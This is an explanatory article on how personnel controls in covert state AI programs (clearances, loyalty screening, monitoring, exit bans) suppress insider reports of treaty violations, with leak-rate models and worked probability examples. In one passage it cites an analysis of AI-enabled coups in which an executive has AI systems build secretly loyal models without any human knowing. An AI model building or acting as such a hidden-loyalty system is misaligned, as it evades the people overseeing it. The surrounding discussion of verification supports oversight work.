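# Personnel controls and defection from secret AI programs

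## What insiders can reveal about a hidden AI program

Personnel controls are measures that a state or company applies to the people in a program, such as background checks before hiring, monitoring of their computers and contacts during employment, and limits on travel abroad. Nuclear laboratories and intelligence agencies have relied on them for decades. Governments and companies now also apply them to strategic AI programs, meaning AI development that a state treats as important to national security. The public knows about many such programs, at least in outline. A covert program is one whose existence or true purpose a state hides from other states or from a body that checks compliance with an agreement.

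Controls that stop a thief or a spy also stop an employee who wants to report a violation to outsiders. This would be important if states agreed to limit AI development, because other governments would want insiders to report cheating. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have drafted one and have begun to ask how compliance could be verified.

### Why a state might hide AI work

The draft comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the most advanced AI development. It permits AI for particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, but restricts research that raises the general capability of AI systems. It bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point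 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and requires approval for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. It also requires any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia data-center chip used as the unit for counting other AI chips.

Suppose an agreement like the draft allows only narrow tools, each built for one kind of task, and forbids autonomous agents. These are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, choosing the steps themselves and acting through computers without a person approving each one. (The draft restricts general capability rather than autonomy, but an inspector would face much the same difficulty.) One signatory declares a laboratory that writes freight-planning software. Most of the staff do that work, but a few dozen train general-purpose agents on chips that no inspector has seen.

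A government might take that risk because it could gain so much. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on deterrence between AI powers, describes how AI systems that do AI research by themselves could improve fast enough to give one state a "strategic monopoly", and how even slower gains could preserve a lead for years. A government might also take the risk out of fear that a rival is doing the same. According to the same paper, a voluntary moratorium would probably fail because each side would suspect the other of working in secret and carry on. Scher and colleagues expect Beijing and Washington each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

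A state that has decided to go ahead with an AI program has further reasons to hide it. Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), argues that governments watching a rival approach a breakthrough would badly want to steal the capability or destroy it. A state that has broken no agreement has the same motive for secrecy, so secrecy alone is weak evidence of a violation.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race to superintelligence, calls secret development "likely impossible given the scale required". If that were right, satellites and chip records would provide most of the evidence of a hidden program, and insiders would be helpful but not necessary. The argument is strong for a project that trains the largest models in one place, but considerably weaker for research.

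### Why AI research is hard to see from outside

A nuclear weapons program needs fissile material and the plants that produce it. AI research, by contrast, leaves no notable physical footprint except chips and data centers, and it needs relatively few chips, according to Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Scher cites an analysis that found researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wants to advance the frontier must eventually use more computing power, which makes it easier to detect.

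How much easier depends on the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked through the question in steps:

| Size in H100-equivalents | What an observer could notice |
|---|---|
| 10,000 (about 10 megawatts) | Cooling plant far too large for the building; satellite images reliably show it |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or a supermarket |
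| 100 | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

The 10,000 figure comes from a single open analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Chip records are also incomplete. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further tracing would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

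An AI program can be concealed in an ordinary-looking industrial building, where equipment arrives in normal shipments and nobody wonders at people going in and out. This is easier than hiding it under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) found that underwater data centers are feasible only under demanding conditions, mostly because large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance.

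Finding the building would not show what its chips are used for. The freight laboratory has a legitimate reason to own chips, and a rack of them looks the same whether it is routing trucks or training an agent. Measurements such as power draw can help distinguish training new models from using finished ones, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider such readings too coarse to establish compliance without finer methods.

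### What the staff know

Some of the people inside a hidden AI program know what its chips are for. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organization RAND, listed who would have information about each type of violation. For a hidden data center, the list includes AI researchers, the officials who gave the order, construction crews, maintenance and security staff, chip and energy suppliers, and procurement clerks. They also counted the contributors named in the developers' papers on GPT-4 (287), Llama 3 (529) and Gemini (1,254). These counts probably leave out data-center and supplier staff, but the companies had no reason to keep their teams small, so a covert project would presumably manage with fewer people.

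People inside a program know different parts of it. An electrician at a hidden site knows that the building draws an unusually large amount of power but may not know why. An engineer on the agent team knows exactly what the system does but may believe that the inspectors have approved it. Baker and colleagues point out that an employee who is unaware of any violation can still know a fact that contradicts what the state has declared. A freight planner, for example, might reveal such a fact without accusing anyone, by mentioning that half the laboratory's chips are always busy with "the other group".

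The number of people who know about a secret program could shrink, because smaller sites employ fewer people and automation may reduce staff even more. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement comes into force. A secret laboratory might then need computing power but hardly any scientists. Baker and colleagues think managers and the staff who build and maintain data centers would still remain. These people could report that a building exists but could say little about its purpose.

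### Four kinds of insider

Everyday language runs together several people who behave quite differently. Take the engineer who trains agents at the freight laboratory.

- As a defector, the engineer leaves the control of the program's state and tells another state, or the public, what is going on. A conference abroad would be one opportunity.
- As a whistleblower, the engineer reports wrongdoing to an authority or to the public, and may well keep the job and stay in the country.
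- As a leaker to the press, the engineer talks to a journalist, usually on condition of anonymity. The story need not concern wrongdoing at all; it may be about a budget or a quarrel between managers.
- As a source recruited by a foreign service, the engineer works secretly for an intelligence agency, which decides what it wants to know and generally prefers that the source stay in place.

One person can move between these roles. Scher and colleagues suggest that states offer asylum to whistleblowers, and a whistleblower who accepts becomes a defector. A leaker who exposes a treaty violation is also a whistleblower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) divides human sources differently, into spies, whistleblowers, unintentional leaks and interviews by international authorities. This list includes people who reveal something by accident,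 in conversation or under questioning, and who matter to a verifier even though they have not decided to inform anyone.

The distinction between whistleblowing and espionage matters politically. Baker and colleagues observe that a state might accept a formal whistleblower program as legitimate and allow its staff to speak privately with inspectors. No state consents to the recruitment of its engineers as spies, though espionage can work without that consent.

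All four need the same things before their information is useful. They need knowledge, but a program that splits its work into compartments can leave each person with too small a piece to interpret. They also need a motive, which can be conscience, money or a grievance, strong enough to outweigh the threat of prison, the loss of a career and the danger to relatives.

Insiders also need a channel for reporting what they know. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, warned that a determined state might physically or digitally block employees from reaching a verifying authority. Encryption is of limited help, because the usual tools protect a message in transit but don't protect a person whose computer is compromised or who is typing in front of a camera.

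Finally, insiders must be believed. Rewards for informants can attract false accusations, and foreign intelligence services worry about fabricators and planted agents. Some claims are easier to corroborate than others. If a technician gives the address of a hidden data center, a satellite operator or an inspector can check the site. If an engineer says that a laboratory declared as doing freight research is training AI agents, someone has to see the code, the records or the machines in use, and the laboratory controls access to all of them.

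### Three families of personnel controls

Each type of control interferes with one or more of these requirements and also has ordinary purposes unrelated to hiding a violation.

- Screening decides who gets in. It includes security clearances, which are official decisions, after investigation, that a person may have access to secrets, and loyalty screening, which looks at allegiance, politics, nationality or foreign ties. Employers use it to keep out spies and people whom a foreign service could buy or blackmail.
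- Surveillance covers people once they are inside. Its modern form is insider-risk monitoring, the continuous watching of employees' devices, access and behavior for signs of theft, leaking or recruitment. Companies use it to protect trade secrets, and Scher notes that the software is already widespread in corporate and classified workplaces.
- Exit control makes leaving a country depend on permission, through passport custody, travel approval or exit bans. States use it to shield staff from recruitment abroad and to keep scarce talent at home; news reports from 2025 and 2026 describe such limits on AI staff in China.

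Personnel controls at an AI lab can have the ordinary purpose of protecting its secrets. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. One person can remember an idea that took only eight chips to find and take it elsewhere. Because important AI research can be this small in scale, a covert program is hard to detect, and an honest lab also has good reason to monitor its staff.

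The families of controls affect the four types of insider differently. An exit ban can stop a defector but may barely hinder a recruited source who can safely send messages from inside the country. Monitoring devices and contacts threatens both that source and the press leaker. Screening acts earliest, by selecting people who are unlikely to want to talk to outsiders.

### The two questions

Proposals for verifying AI agreements rely heavily on insiders. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such proposals, nearly all from 2025, and five of them include protections for whistleblowers. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, three of the six layers of verification depend wholly or partly on personnel. Scher judged in 2026 that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. But Baker and colleagues point out that a violator could weaken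 this approach by confining the work to a small group of well-vetted and closely watched people, and might do so for security reasons anyway.

Personnel controls reduce the informant signal, meaning the evidence that outsiders gain from insiders' reports and from the absence of reports. If several hundred people could speak freely about the freight laboratory and none reported anything amiss, their silence would be somewhat reassuring. The same silence would be less reassuring from forty people who have passed a loyalty check, work on monitored machines and cannot travel. Working out how much less requires a probability calculation.

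The controls themselves may also be evidence of a covert program. Even if a foreign government never sees the agents, it may learn that the laboratory has started collecting its engineers' passports. A state with a covert program would have reason to do this, but so would a state that had just lost a valuable trade secret to a competitor.

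## How personnel controls change what silence means

Suppose three years pass and nobody from the freight laboratory has told outsiders about its agents. How much this should reassure another government depends on how likely a report would have been if the agents existed. Baker and colleagues write that the effectiveness of a whistleblower program depends on the "number and loyalty of accomplices". A short formula uses both to estimate the probability of a report.

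### The silence formula

Let N be the number of insiders who know the program's true purpose, which excludes people like the electrician. Let p be the yearly chance that each of these insiders produces a report that reaches and convinces an outside government. Let T be the number of years.

One insider gets through one year without producing such a report with probability 1 − p. If the insiders act independently, the chance that all N of them do so for T years is (1 − p)<sup>NT</sup>. When p is small, this is almost exactly

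chance of silence ≈ e<sup>−NpT</sup>

where e is the constant 2.718. The product NpT is the number of convincing reports to expect over the whole period. If it is 1, the chance of silence is 37%; if it is 3, the chance is 5%.

We can write p as the product of the chance that an insider tries to report in a given year, the chance that the attempt gets through, and the chance that the recipients believe it.

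Screening mainly lowers the first factor, willingness. Surveillance also lowers willingness, since people who expect to be caught are less likely to try, and it can intercept attempts. It may make reports less believable as well, because an engineer who cannot copy a file without setting off an alarm will have no documents to support their account. Exit control mostly stops reports from getting through, but it also makes them harder to believe, because foreign officials cannot question an engineer at length in person if the engineer cannot leave the country.

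The factors affect each other. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers cases from 1978 to 2020 and finds that fear of retaliation discouraged reporting in over 40% of them. Doubt that anyone would act on the report was another common deterrent. A control that makes reports less believable will therefore probably make insiders less willing to report. Simply multiplying the factors leaves out this effect.

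### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative. An outside government initially estimates a 10% chance that the laboratory is running a covert program. If one exists, 500 insiders know about it.

| | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year that an insider tries to report | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Chance that the attempt gets through | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the recipients believe it | 0.4 | 0.2 |
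| p, the product of the three | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Chance of three silent years if the program exists | 22% | 86% |
| Outside estimate after three silent years | 2.4% | 8.7% |

The last row assumes that 100 of every 1,000 laboratories hide a program. Without controls, about 22 of those 100 stay silent for three years. The 900 honest laboratories also stay silent, since they have nothing to report, so 22 of the 922 silent laboratories (2.4%) are hiding a program. With controls, 86 of the 100 stay silent, so 86 of the 986 silent laboratories (8.7%) are hiding one.

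The chance of silence in the table is also a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a covert program exists divided by its probability if none exists. An honest laboratory is certain to be silent here, so the denominator is 1 and the ratio is 0.22 without controls and 0.86 with them. A ratio of 1 would mean that silence carries no information.

No single control in the example is very strong. One halves willingness, another halves belief, and a third cuts the chance of getting through by a factor of 2.5. Together they cut p tenfold, so thirty years of silence would reassure the outside government only as much as three years did before.

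According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency's modeling standards use a benchmark of about a 90% chance of detecting a state's diversion of a significant amount of nuclear material. In the example, the chance of detection through insiders alone would reach 90% after 4.6 years without personnel controls and after 46 years with them.

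The calculation also assumes that the government learns nothing from seeing the controls themselves.

### A few people carry much of the risk

So far we have assumed that every insider has the same p, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that 5 of the 500 each have a 5% chance per year of producing a convincing report, perhaps because they are angry with their managers and have family abroad, while the other 495 each have a 0.05% chance. The expected number of reports barely changes, and the chance of three silent years is still about 22%, but half of the expected reports now come from 1% of the staff.

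If the laboratory replaces 4 of those 5 with ordinary staff, the chance of silence rises from 22% to 41%. To get the same result by pressuring everyone, it would have to cut every employee's p by 40%. Replacing four people at random would usually change nothing. How much screening helps a covert program therefore depends on whether it can identify the risky few, which is a separate empirical question.

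The replacement also has to happen early. If the laboratory removes an employee who has already learned the secret, that person still knows it and may have a new grievance. Ordinary turnover has a similar effect. If 50 of the 500 leave each year and are replaced, about 650 people will know the secret by the end of the third year. N should include the 150 who have left, who no longer work on monitored machines.

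### What exposed secrets suggest about p

The value of p in the example was made up. The best-known attempt to estimate a real one is by Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. Grimes wanted to know whether a conspiracy such as a faked moon landing could have stayed secret. He treated leaks as a Poisson process, in which events occur at random moments at a steady average rate, and assumed that one leak from any participant would end the conspiracy.

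Grimes estimated p from three American cases that insiders exposed: PRISM, an internet surveillance program of the National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin had become available; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic science. For each case, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time it happened, then solved for p. The last two columns of the table apply his rates to the example of 500 insiders, three years and a 10% starting estimate.

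| Case | People counted | Years to exposure | p, per million people per year | Chance of silence | Outside estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 | 99.4% | 9.9% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 | 99.4% | 9.9% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 | 69% | 7.1% |

On the same scale, p in the worked example was 1,000 without controls and 100 with them. If the PRISM rate applied to the freight laboratory, an outside government could learn almost nothing from three years of silence, and further controls would make no practical difference.

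Grimes used the lowest rate throughout, which favors the conspirators, and still found that a hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have a 95% chance of exposure within 3.68 years. The risk is that high because so many people are involved. At the same rate, secrecy looks easy for a group the size of an AI team. By Grimes's figures, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with only a 5% risk of exposure. Ross calculated in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that a secret shared by 100 people would have about a 4% chance of exposure in a century and would take some 7,327 years to reach 95%.

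(Grimes's formula differs slightly from the one above, because it caps the rate at one expected exposure per year. This is important for conspiracies of hundreds of thousands, but changes the percentages in the table by less than two points.)

### The criticisms of Grimes

Grimes deliberately counted whole institutions, since a larger N gives a lower p. The 30,000 is the NSA's entire staff, and the 6,700 is a modern figure for all officers of the Public Health Service. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that only hundreds or even tens of people might have known about PRISM. If 300 people knew, the same six years imply a p of about 409 per million, and the chance of silence in the freight example drops from 99.4% to 54%. If 30 knew, it drops to 0.2%. So this one case can support nearly any conclusion about the laboratory, depending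 on a headcount that nobody outside the NSA can check.

The choice of cases biases the estimate in the other direction, because all three secrets came out and any that never did are missing from the data. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that we therefore cannot know what share of conspiracies fail. Grimes accepted that the selection might make his p too high, but thought his cautious choices elsewhere more than made up for it. The size of each bias is unknown, so one cannot simply be subtracted from the other.

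Three cases are also very few, and the largest rate is about sixty times the smallest. In a discussion on the journal's website, Robbins argued that no general p could be drawn from them, and the paper's handling editor, Chris Bauch, answered that three estimates were better than none. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) had opened the discussion with a different complaint, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Where Grimes let the number of conspirators shrink over time, his curves showed the total chance of exposure going down, which is impossible because exposure can't be undone. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the faulty equation with one that adds up the risk year by year. Results for a constant N, including all those used here, did not change.

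Hagen's remaining objections are more useful for deciding what N and p should mean. He draws on the philosopher M Dentith, who pointed out that the three people who exposed these cases worked in or for the institutions and came across the conspiracies without having taken part in them. If that is typical, N should include people like the freight planners, who are outside the agent team but well placed to notice it. Hagen doubts that anyone could measure such a group.

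Hagen also rejects the assumption that a single leak is enough, because apparent confessions often fail to convince anyone. In the FBI case, for example, Frederic Whitehurst, the scientist who exposed it, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, but they ignored him. He was clearly willing throughout, but the other two factors were close to zero for those five years.

These rates already reflect some personnel controls. Robbins notes that two of the three cases come from law enforcement or the security services, where secrecy is part of the job and breaking it has serious consequences. The rates therefore can't show how often people would talk in a laboratory without such controls, which is the comparison a verifier needs.

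### Shared loyalties and changing rates

The formula multiplies probabilities as if each insider decided alone. But insiders share managers, fears and beliefs about the project, so they tend to be loyal or restless together. Suppose an outside government thinks p is equally likely to be 0.01% for every insider or 0.19% for every insider. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of three silent years is 46%, about twice what the formula gives for the average. This kind of uncertainty always makes silence more likely than it would be if p were known to equal the average, so the formula overstates how reassuring silence is.

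Colleagues can also influence one another directly. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models reporting in Britain's National Health Service through coalitions that form inside the organization. If a doubtful engineer will speak only once a colleague agrees, monitoring private conversations could prevent the report even though neither has tried to contact an outsider. Reports that imitate a first convincing one do not affect the calculation, because the silence has already ended.

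A constant p is doubtful too. In his 2021 follow-up, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes calls the process "memoryless", meaning that someone who has kept quiet for ten years is as likely to talk next year as someone who learned the secret yesterday. Beri and Baker's cases suggest otherwise, since at least 67% of their whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it.

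If reports come early, the first silent year is the most informative. In the version without controls, 1.5 convincing reports would be expected over three years. If two-thirds of them fall in the first year, one silent year lowers the outside estimate from 10% to 3.9%, compared with 6.3% at a steady rate. Two more silent years lower it to 2.4%, the same as at a steady rate. After that, silence from veterans would add little, and most new information would come from recent recruits and people whose circumstances had changed.

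There are reasons not to rely on that 67%. Beri and Baker sampled 30 well-known cases, mostly American. All of them involved whistleblowers who succeeded, so the sample leaves out people who never spoke. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organization, while over 80% of the last ones went outside. In a covert state program, an internal complaint would probably go to the managers keeping the secret, who could take away the employee's access before any outsider heard the complaint.

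The rate might also rise. Grimes suggested that removing conspirators quickly would spread panic among those who remained, making each more likely to talk. A purge meant to protect a program could have the same effect.

### False reports

In the worked example, only a real program can produce a convincing report, so a single one proves that a program exists. Suppose instead that fabricators and honestly mistaken people have a 10% chance of producing at least one convincing false report in three years, whether or not a program exists. Silence means the same as before, because false reports are equally likely in both cases. But a convincing report is now much weaker evidence. Hearing at least one raises the outside estimate from 10% to 47% without controls, and only to 20% with them.

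Controls on a laboratory's staff don't restrain a fabricator who has never worked there, so they make true reports rarer but leave false ones as common as before. For a verifier, silence from a tightly controlled program is therefore less reassuring, and a report is weaker evidence unless something else confirms it.

### When AI systems replace staff

N may be the hardest part of the formula to know. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development. As long as people do most of the research, an outside government can at least list those who might be involved. If AI systems take over the work, as Scher expects, the list becomes less useful, because AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers.

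A smaller staff makes silence more likely, as stricter controls do. If N falls from 500 to 50 and p stays at 0.1%, the chance of three silent years is 86%, the same as with 500 controlled staff. If the remaining 50 are also under the controls, the chance rises to 98.5%, and three years of silence leave the outside estimate at 9.9%. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, an analysis of how a small group could use AI to seize power, describes an extreme case in which a chief executive directs an AI workforce to build secretly loyal systems "without any humans knowing". A less extreme project would keep some staff, but only those who knew its purpose would count toward N.

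Cutting N may also lower p. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives several reasons spies got into the Manhattan Project, one of which is that wartime counterintelligence could not be choosy about talent. A program that needs 50 people can turn away far more candidates than one that needs 500, and can watch each hire more closely. But each member of a small team is likely to understand more of the project. At least 90% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied knew the general nature and scope of the wrongdoing, and a report from someone with that knowledge should be easier to believe.

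An outside government will usually have to guess N, the number of insiders, and should revise its guess as silence continues. Suppose it thinks that a hidden program, if there is one, is equally likely to have 500 insiders or 50, with no special controls in either case. After three silent years, its estimate of the chance that a program exists falls from 10% to 5.7%. But the chance that the program, if it exists, has only 50 insiders rises from 50% to 79%, because a program with 500 would more likely have produced a report by then.

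## Security clearances and loyalty screening

A laboratory can lower the chance that an employee will report it by screening job candidates before they learn its secret. In the freight example, replacing four risky employees nearly doubled the chance of three years without a report, but only because the laboratory somehow knew which four to replace. Governments have been trying to identify risky employees for about eighty years, mostly to keep out spies.

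### How an American clearance works

Applicants for a US security clearance need a government agency, or a company with a classified contract, to sponsor them for a particular job. They fill in a long questionnaire about relatives, past addresses, debts, drug use, foreign travel and foreign contacts. Investigators compare the answers with police, court and credit records, and for the higher clearances they also interview former employers, neighbors and friends. Some agencies add a polygraph test. A trained official called an adjudicator then reviews the file and decides whether to grant the clearance.

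Since June 2017, adjudicators throughout the executive branch have used a single set of rules, the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, usually known as SEAD 4. The Director of National Intelligence issued them as Security Executive Agent. The Department of Energy, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, uses them for access to classified matter and special nuclear material.

SEAD 4 has 13 guidelines, and three of them deal with loyalty in the everyday sense:

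- Allegiance covers support for espionage, sabotage or terrorism against the United States. It also covers sympathy with groups that use illegal means to stop officials from doing their jobs.
- Foreign influence covers relatives, friends, property and business interests abroad that another state could use to tempt or threaten the applicant.
- Foreign preference covers conduct that puts another country first, such as taking a post in a foreign government or hiding a foreign passport.

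The other ten deal with sexual behavior, personal conduct, money, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computers. Many of these matter because a foreign intelligence service could use gambling debts or an embarrassing secret to recruit someone.

Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. Debts count for less if a divorce or a lost job caused them and the applicant is paying them back. A second citizenship is not disqualifying by itself. According to ClearanceJobs (2017), a trade publication, loosening the foreign-preference rule was the only major change after eight years of review. The adjudicator must weigh the "whole person", including how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened and what motivated it, but must resolve any doubt in favor of national security.

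A favorable decision does not last forever. The government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and those with Secret clearances every ten. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which automated checks of criminal, financial and other records alert officials to changes. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Policy Guidance* lists companion directives that oblige cleared people to report certain events and let investigators collect their public social media posts. (Employers' monitoring of staff at work is a separate system.)

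An agency can suspend a clearance while it investigates a concern. A person who loses a clearance usually loses the job too, and may lose the career if most employers in the field do classified work. The employee can reply and ask for a review, but SEAD 4 gives no right to go to court. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and largely kept judges out of such decisions. Potential informants know that an agency can end an employee's career because of doubts, without proving any offense.

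### China's rules for people who handle secrets

China revised its State Secrets Law in February 2024, effective that May. The law requires employers to review people before appointing them to posts that involve state secrets. Such staff must have "good political quality" and good conduct, and they must complete secrecy training and sign a written pledge. Employers sort them into core, important and general grades, according to how much secret material the post involves. All of them need approval to travel abroad.

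The controls continue after a person leaves the post. During China's "declassification period", former staff may not take jobs or leave the country in breach of the secrecy rules. The period usually lasts three to five years for core staff, two to three for important staff and one to two for general staff. Their duty to keep the secrets never expires. Americans who have held clearances also sign nondisclosure agreements that never expire, but most can change jobs or travel abroad without permission. Narrower rules apply to some groups, such as former intelligence officers who want to work for foreign governments.

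The declassification period keeps controls on staff after they leave. In the freight example, 150 people who knew the secret had left the laboratory by the end of the third year. If all of them were core staff under the Chinese rules, they would all still face limits on work and travel at that point.

These rules cover people who handle state secrets, which most AI engineers at Chinese companies presumably do not. The Chinese standard is also easier to use against dissenters than the American one, because it requires good political quality. Under the Security Executive Agent's guidelines, there is "no positive test for allegiance", so American adjudicators look for signs of its absence. Interpreting those signs also leaves room for political judgment, and American officials have used it.

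### When screening punishes dissent

President Truman's Executive Order 9835, signed in March 1947, set up loyalty checks for everyone in the civilian executive branch. A loyalty board could recommend dismissal if it found reasonable grounds to believe an employee was disloyal. The evidence could include "sympathetic association" with any organization on a list the attorney general drew up, and the accused often could not learn who had informed on them. The historian Robert Justin Goldstein cites estimates of 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations between 1947 and 1956. Seth Richardson, who chaired the program's review board, told senators in 1950 that it had not uncovered a single case of espionage.

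President Eisenhower replaced the order in 1953 with one that also covered reliability and character. It required that a person's employment be "clearly consistent" with the interests of national security. SEAD 4 still uses that phrase and cites Eisenhower's order among its legal authorities.

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, was the most famous person to fail the new test. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program, suspended the clearance he held as a consultant. Its charges included his prewar ties to communists, lies he had told to security officers, and his opposition to building the hydrogen bomb.

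A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. It found that he was a loyal citizen who had been discreet with atomic secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing enough to raise doubts about his future role. The commission upheld the result four to one. Its majority based their opinion on his associations and defects of character, and denied that his advice on the bomb had counted against him. In 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

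A board could accept that a scientist was loyal and still remove him, partly because he had argued against a weapon. In a covert AI program, an engineer who argues that the agents violate an agreement would be an obvious candidate for removal, but would already know the secret by then.

### How well screening finds spies

No one has published a measure of how accurately the whole clearance process identifies spies, because undetected spies do not appear in any record. Researchers have tested the polygraph, which is one part of the process. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council calculated what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies, using either a strict pass mark set to catch most of the spies or a lenient one set to avoid failing innocent employees.

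| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The council assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This was slightly better than the typical result in the studies it reviewed. The council also thought that accuracy was almost certainly lower in screening than in tests about a known incident.

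The results look poor because spies are rare. Under the strict setting, a spy is five times as likely to fail as an innocent employee (80% against 16%), which makes failure fairly good evidence. But there are 999 innocent employees for every spy, so nearly everyone who fails is innocent. This is the base-rate problem, and it affects any imperfect test for a rare trait, including a background check. Loosening the pass mark would fail fewer innocent employees but miss more spies. The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to justify relying on it to screen employees for security. SEAD 4 forbids agencies to act against anyone solely because of an examiner's reading of the charts.

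A test can still influence people who believe it works. The council accepted that polygraph examinations might deter some violations and prompt some confessions regardless of their accuracy. An engineer who expects one every few years may be less willing to contact an outsider, even if the examinations never identify anybody.

We can apply the council's error rates to the freight laboratory, where 5 of 500 employees are much more likely than the rest to report. This assumes, generously, that a test could identify such people as well as the polygraph identifies spies. The strict setting would flag 4 of the 5, along with 79 of the other 495. Turning away all 83 would raise the chance that nobody reports for three years from 22% to 41%. The lenient setting would flag one of the 5 and two of the others, and turning those three away would raise the chance only to 26%.

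For an ordinary employer, 79 wrongful rejections would be a serious loss, and unfair to the people rejected. They may matter little to a small covert program that can be selective. The base-rate problem therefore limits screening most where the government has to treat people fairly or where talent is scarce.

### Whether screening also removes people of conscience

Clearance systems are meant to exclude people who would betray secrets to an enemy. A verifier needs to know whether these systems also exclude people who would report a violation of an agreement because they thought the violation was wrong.

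Parts of SEAD 4 suggest that clearance screening can work against people who disclose safety concerns. Suppose an engineer once told a journalist that a former employer had concealed safety tests. Under the personal conduct guideline, releasing proprietary information or breaking a written commitment to an employer counts against an applicant. The adjudicator may consider a good motive but must decide doubtful cases against the engineer. The allegiance guideline treats placing another country's interests above those of the United States as a warning sign, and an official could describe a report to a foreign government that way.

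Foreign-influence checks also remove people with a sister in Toronto or a former professor in Zurich. They might be no more willing than their colleagues to report the program, but they would have someone abroad to tell and somewhere to go. Researchers with strong moral objections to secret weapons work probably screen themselves out by never applying.

However, investigators examine a person's past, which may not show whether they would object on grounds of conscience. A new employee who has not yet learned of the violation has had no reason to object to it. Candor, reliability and respect for rules also count in an applicant's favor under the guidelines, and someone with those qualities might be especially disturbed to discover that the government was breaking its word. Americans who had passed every check have exposed secret programs.

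American law bars agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a lawful disclosure to an inspector general or to Congress. A report to another government would not normally qualify for this protection.

Nobody seems to have measured how these effects balance. American screening probably excludes more informants who want money or have strong foreign ties than informants who act on principle, because records show debts and relatives abroad but rarely show principles. If half of the expected reports from the freight laboratory would come from people acting on conscience, and screening eliminated all the others, the chance of three years without a report would rise from 22% to 47%. An outside government that initially put the chance of a secret program at 10% would still lower its estimate to 5% after those three years. Screening for political conformity could reduce the remaining half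 too, though it would also encourage applicants to hide their views.

### Clearances for AI laboratories

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would take over the most advanced AI work. He thought the people doing that work would need extreme vetting, security clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. These measures cover all three families of personnel controls, and he justified them entirely as a way to stop Chinese espionage.

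AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) examines what it would take to screen staff for a secret project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any kind of intellectual work. A standard government background check can take months or even years. By some measures, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, so investigators might never clear a large share of the people the project wanted. But Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of AI security, told the magazine that the strictest rules need to apply only to small groups working directly on the most advanced models. Most staff never need to read a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system.

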